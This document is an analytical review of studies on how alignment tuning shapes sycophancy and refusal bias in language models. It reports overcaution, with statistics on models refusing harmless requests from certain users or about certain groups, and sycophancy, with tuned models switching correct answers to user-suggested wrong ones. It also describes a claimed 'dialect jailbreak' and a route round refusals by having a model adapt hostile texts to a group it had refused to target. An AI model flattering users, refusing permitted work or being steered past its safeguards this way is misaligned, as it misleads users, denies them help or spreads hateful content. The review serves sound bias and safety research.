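A July 2026 study of misleading hints gives better evidence that fine-tuning makes models defer to the user. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with seven to nine billion parameters. It added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one.

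Llama 3.1 8B switched away from a correct answer 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after tuning. In Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, the base model's count was also less than 4% of the tuned model's. Only Qwen switched more often before tuning (5,580 times) than after (about 3,680), possibly because its developers had used tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. Raw counts also make weaker models look better, because they have fewer correct answers to switch from.

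For each kind of cue, the researchers then used Fuentes and Mueller's averaging method to find an internal direction that points from resisting the cue to giving in to it. Subtracting this direction while the tuned models answered restored 7% to 20% of the lost correct answers, while subtracting a random direction restored under 5%, so the direction has some causal role in the loss.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same signal in base models by measuring how well activations separated the questions on which the tuned model had switched from those on which it had resisted. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen switched question ranks above a randomly chosen resisted one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the four base models other than Qwen, adding the cue raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the same questions without it. In the tuned models, the score was 0.20 to 0.31 above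 that of a random direction. They describe this as a threefold to fivefold strengthening, but the multiple is approximate because the two figures use different baselines.

The result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning also makes a model more sensitive to who the user seems to be. None of the seven cues concerned identity, and a biography from a Russian village, unlike a remark that the answer is C, doesn't point to a particular wrong answer. The study also gives a reason not to generalize from one cue to another. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer from the model both anchor the model to a wrong choice, but their internal directions differed and, in Llama, were partly opposite.

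Even if the finding did extend to identity, it would not show that annotators' preferences were the main cause. Gupta and colleagues had the intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2. Among questions the model could answer correctly without a cue, the share on which it gave in to the cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The internal signal was also almost as strong after SFT (0.755) as in the final model (0.759). In this one model, most of the susceptibility came from imitating example answers, before any training on which of two answers people preferred.

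## Audits of finished models: who gets refused

Refusals come almost entirely from fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of refusals or reward it for refusing, whereas wrong answers can come from any stage of training. Two models built from the same base can therefore behave very differently. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-32B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, which Alibaba also fine-tuned into its own chat model. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave both fine-tuned models 655 harmful requests. Alibaba's model never produced unsafe content, while DeepSeek's produced it 15.7% of the time.

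Refusals are therefore a good place to look for effects of fine-tuning. But they reflect annotators' preferences less directly, because companies often decide in advance what a model should refuse and write those rules into the instructions.

A high refusal rate can help or harm a group, depending on the group's role in the conversation and on whether the request is harmful.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
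|---|---|---|
| A member of the group is asking | The user is denied help | A refusal is right, whoever asks |
| Someone is asking about the group | The user can't discuss or learn about the group | A refusal protects the group |

If one model refuses to explain tax rules to Muslim users and another refuses to write insults about Muslims, both could have a high "refusal rate for Muslims".

### Stated identity and dialect

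In a study presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, Haq and Saldías tested how refusals vary with who is asking. They collected more than 24,000 responses from a Gemma and a Qwen model. In half of the conditions, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or White man and a sales executive. In the other half, the user gave no personal details and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE. Qwen never refused, so the refusal rates below are for Gemma alone, with 2,201 prompts in each condition.

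| Sign of the user's group | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 28.9% |
| Stated White identity | 20.7% |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 18.8% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| SAE, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 0.8% |

Users who said they were Black were refused 8.2 percentage points more often than users who said they were White, or 7.5 points more often in the researchers' statistical model. The paper also reports a 400% increase in the odds of refusal, based on a model that estimates a separate baseline for every prompt. In the overall totals, the odds were 56% higher.

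Most of the increase came from giving a biography at all. The refusal rate for the White sales executive was 16 points higher than for a user who wrote in SAE and gave no biography, and the rate for the Singaporean sales executive was slightly lower than for the White one. So a minority identity did not always lead to more refusals than a majority one.

The researchers call the low refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training. But they are comparing AAE prompts without a biography to SAE prompts with one. Without biographies, Gemma refused slightly more often in AAE (119 times) than in SAE (100). Only Singaporean English, with 18 refusals, was clearly below SAE.

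Even that result may not be due to dialect. The researchers signaled each dialect with a single instruction placed before every prompt. Both dialect instructions were much more casual than the SAE one, and both mentioned needing help, which the SAE instruction without a biography did not. The experiment cannot separate the effects of dialect from those of informality and other differences in wording, which would take several instructions in each dialect, including some in casual SAE.

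Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were requests for a fuller prompt, which suggests another explanation for the effect of biographies. A personal introduction may make the model treat the exchange as a conversation, in which an unfinished sentence looks like a mistake. For example, Gemma ended one answer to the Black user by wishing him luck with his sales work. Explicit refusals, which are more likely to come from safety training, were most common for the White user (15, against 7 for the Black user). Treating the exchange as a conversation does not explain the extra 8 points for Black users, who would still have to repeat their requests more often.

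The evidence that dialect users get less filtered content is also weak. The researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer expressed a negative view, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singaporean English than for SAE prompts without a biography. Stating an identity made answers about politics and about religion less negative, both by about 0.03, but this comparison groups plain SAE with the two dialects. One of the paper's examples of a blunter answer to a dialect user, which mentions a politician's conviction for corruption, appears in the appendix as a reply to a plain SAE prompt.

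### Personas given to the model

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. They gave 16 open models three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and rating its offensiveness. Each prompt combined a randomly chosen persona with one of nine wordings.

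Refusal rates varied more by model and task than by persona. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. For offensiveness, the rate ranged from zero for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B. Among personas, the average refusal rate was highest for a Black person (14.7%) and a White person (12.3%), followed by transgender and Muslim people at a little over 8%. It was 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person.

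In some models, the persona accounted for almost all the refusals. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of requests to rate offensiveness when given a persona and none without one. But small changes in wording could matter just as much. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely. These were about a third of the prompts, and its overall refusal rate was 13.2%, so it must have refused almost none of the rest, which told it to reply with only a label.

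These results provide little evidence about how the models treat real users, because the prompts asked how a persona, such as "a Black person", would label a text. A Black user who asks whether a message is offensive isn't asking the model to speak for a whole group. Refusing to speak for a group can be sensible, since models given a Black profile in Occhipinti and colleagues' study exaggerated what offends Black annotators. The refusals are a more direct problem for researchers and developers who use models to simulate people's opinions.

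*Behavioral Coherence (2025)* asked models to answer a survey about abortion as women with different backgrounds. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it did so for 8% to 10% of the 627 personas in each run. It refused 60% of personas aged 15 to 18, compared with 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. It also refused 75% of personas whose race was "Other", compared with 8.1% of White ones. The paper attributes these differences to safety filters that are strictest for vulnerable people. Caution about playing a minor in a conversation about abortion might be justified, but it would not explain the difference by race.

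Giving the persona to the user instead makes the test more relevant but creates other problems. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans (2024)* used user biographies written by GPT-3.5. Only the women's biographies mentioned gender, and the paper warns of many such confounding differences. Poole-Dayan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of denied help in Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated foreign users, although the biographies in that study were caricatures too.

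### Harmful requests about different groups

A group benefits when a model refuses a request for harmful content about it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, turned 800 harmful requests into templates and inserted the names of 41 groups into each one, one at a time. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

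Across the three models, refusal rates were highest for requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews, and lowest for those about Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists. In one example, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. The gender pattern did not hold for GPT-4o, whose refusal rates did not differ significantly between the five gender groups tested.

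The researchers call this selective refusal bias, but the same template can be more harmful for some groups than for others. One template asks for a news report that blames a group for global conflicts. A report blaming Jews would repeat an old conspiracy theory that has been used to justify violence, while one blaming Taoists would not. A model that weighed the likely harm should refuse the request about Jews more readily. It should still refuse both, so the uneven rates are a weakness even if some of the difference is reasonable.

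That weakness can also harm the better-protected groups. Khorramrouz and Levy took hostile texts that Llama had written about one group and asked it to adapt them to a group it had refused to target. Annotators judged that the adaptation succeeded in about 90% of 500 cases, although they often disagreed about texts that had become milder.

### Harmless prompts and protection for disabled people

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often more than 20 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they produced unsafe content. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a writer who expressed pride in being Jewish, so a safeguard against hate speech blocked a member of a group it was meant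 to protect.

The paper also concludes that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but its results for individual models do not support this as a general pattern. Airavata, a small Indian model, was the only one in which a disability group was clearly the worst protected. It produced unsafe content for 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. DeepSeek's 7B model had its lowest rate for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for Jewish people (0.59%), and four models had their highest rate for women.

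Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The researchers used two language models as judges, which agreed closely on refusals but much less on unsafe content. Llama 3.1 8B's overall unsafe rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other, a difference several times larger than any between groups for that model.

A model that refuses more does not necessarily protect people better. Airavata refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts and still had the highest rate of unsafe content in response to the hostile ones. On OR-Bench, which includes many harmless requests that look risky, refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated across all the models.

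### Refusals across training stages and model versions

Few studies track refusals through the stages of training. Shen and colleagues tracked the safety of answers in different languages across these stages, but no published study seems to compare refusals of harmless requests from different user groups after SFT and again after preference fine-tuning.

Studies that don't compare user groups show that preference fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. *Similar Models Learn Differently (2026)* applied DPO to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points from their level after SFT, and by 6.8 points in a version whose pretraining had ended with safety-related text.

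*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages (2026)* used DPO to train models to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The models then refused every harmful prompt in Hausa and 11% of harmless ones, a lower rate of mistaken refusals than after SFT alone. But the quality of the refusals fell. After SFT, 32% to 45% of responses to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality, whereas after DPO about 95% of refusals were of low quality. Preference fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at deciding when to refuse a group of speakers while making its replies to them less fluent.

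Kondapally and colleagues provide a rare comparison of refusals by dialect. They tried to train models to give AAE and SAE tweets the same trait ratings. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of SAE tweets when they were presented separately. Afterwards, it refused 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap barely changed, from 3 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio of the AAE refusal rate to the SAE rate rose from 1.08 to 1.9. The training did not use preference pairs, and the model was rating the people who wrote the tweets, not its own users.

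Successive versions of the same model family provide more data, though they differ in size and pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The next table combines Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' offensiveness task with three of Al Hasan and Biswas' measures. The Wikipedia prompts come from BOLD, a dataset Haq and Saldías also used.

| Model | Refused to rate offensiveness | Refused harmless Wikipedia prompts | Refused harmless statements about minorities | Complied unsafely with harmful requests |
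|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.5% | 8.9% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 2.8% | 17.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested | 0.01% | 2.0% | 4.4% |

Meta's later models refuse far fewer harmless prompts, although their refusal rate for statements about minorities first rose and then fell. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behavior is stable within model families, but this describes Qwen much better than Llama. In contrast to Meta's overall decline, refusals to rate offensiveness rose from 0.2% with Google's Gemma 7B to 13.2% with Gemma 2 9B.

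These changes make it risky to apply old audit results to current chatbots. It is also unclear whether gaps between groups shrink as average refusal rates fall.

### Identity words and meaning

Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react more to identity words than to the meaning of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers (2026)* describes how this could happen. It defines a refusal trigger as the wording that remains after removing the openly harmful part of a harmful training example. In an invented example, removing "humiliating" from "Write a humiliating joke about Muslim women" leaves a harmless request, which a model trained to refuse the original may also learn to refuse. The study found that, in models' internal states, the harmless requests they refused were closer to such triggers than the ones they answered. If safety data often name the same few groups, those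 names could become triggers.

Some of the audit results fit this explanation. Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study, White personas drew almost as many refusals as Black ones, which is easier to explain as a reaction to words for race than as an effort to protect minorities.

Comparing English and Swahili seems to be a more direct test, because translation changes the words but keeps most of the meaning. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups in each language. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences, including 104 about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

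The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this is probably that group's share of all 169 refusals. The researchers used 50 sentence templates, so a 17.8% refusal rate would mean 8.9 refusals, while 30 out of 169 is 17.8%. If the figure is a share of all refusals, GPT-5.2 refused about 30 of the 50 English prompts about a Black person.

The result shows that GPT-5.2's refusals depended on the language, but not that the model ignored meaning. GPT-5.2 may understand Swahili less well, or its safety training may have covered mostly English. Native speakers also found systematic errors in the machine translations. Some of the English refusals were not clearly mistakes, although the researchers assume they all were. One template begins "A [group] is known for", which invites a stereotype. GPT-5.2's completions about race contained stereotypes 39% of the time in English and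 51% in Swahili. The lack of refusals in Swahili could explain much of that difference, since a refusal contains no stereotype.

Other evidence contradicts the idea that identity words alone are enough to cause a refusal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used the same personas in every task, yet models refused to rate offensiveness about ten times as often as they refused logic questions. In Khorramrouz and Levy's study, replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference, and Llama usually agreed to rewrite a hostile text even though the request named a group it had previously refused to target. The evidence better fits the explanation that naming a group makes a refusal more likely when the request already resembles something the model learned to refuse.

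Wording also affects the answers that models do give. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms also differ in what they imply, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the question. When users described themselves, their stated political ideology changed the answers far more than their race, gender, age or education did.

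If models learn refusals partly from surface wording, developers may be able to reduce mistaken refusals by changing the answers used in training. *Refuse without Refusal (2026)* compared safety training on refusal statements with safety training on explanations of why a request is a problem. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests, whether the safety data contained 256 examples or 2,048. The comparison does not show whether training on explanations also narrows gaps between groups.

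*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions (2025)* describes two OpenAI models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned to give a safe answer where possible. Giving both models the same harmless requests with different stated identities and dialects could help show how much of any gap in refusals between user groups comes from the safety training.
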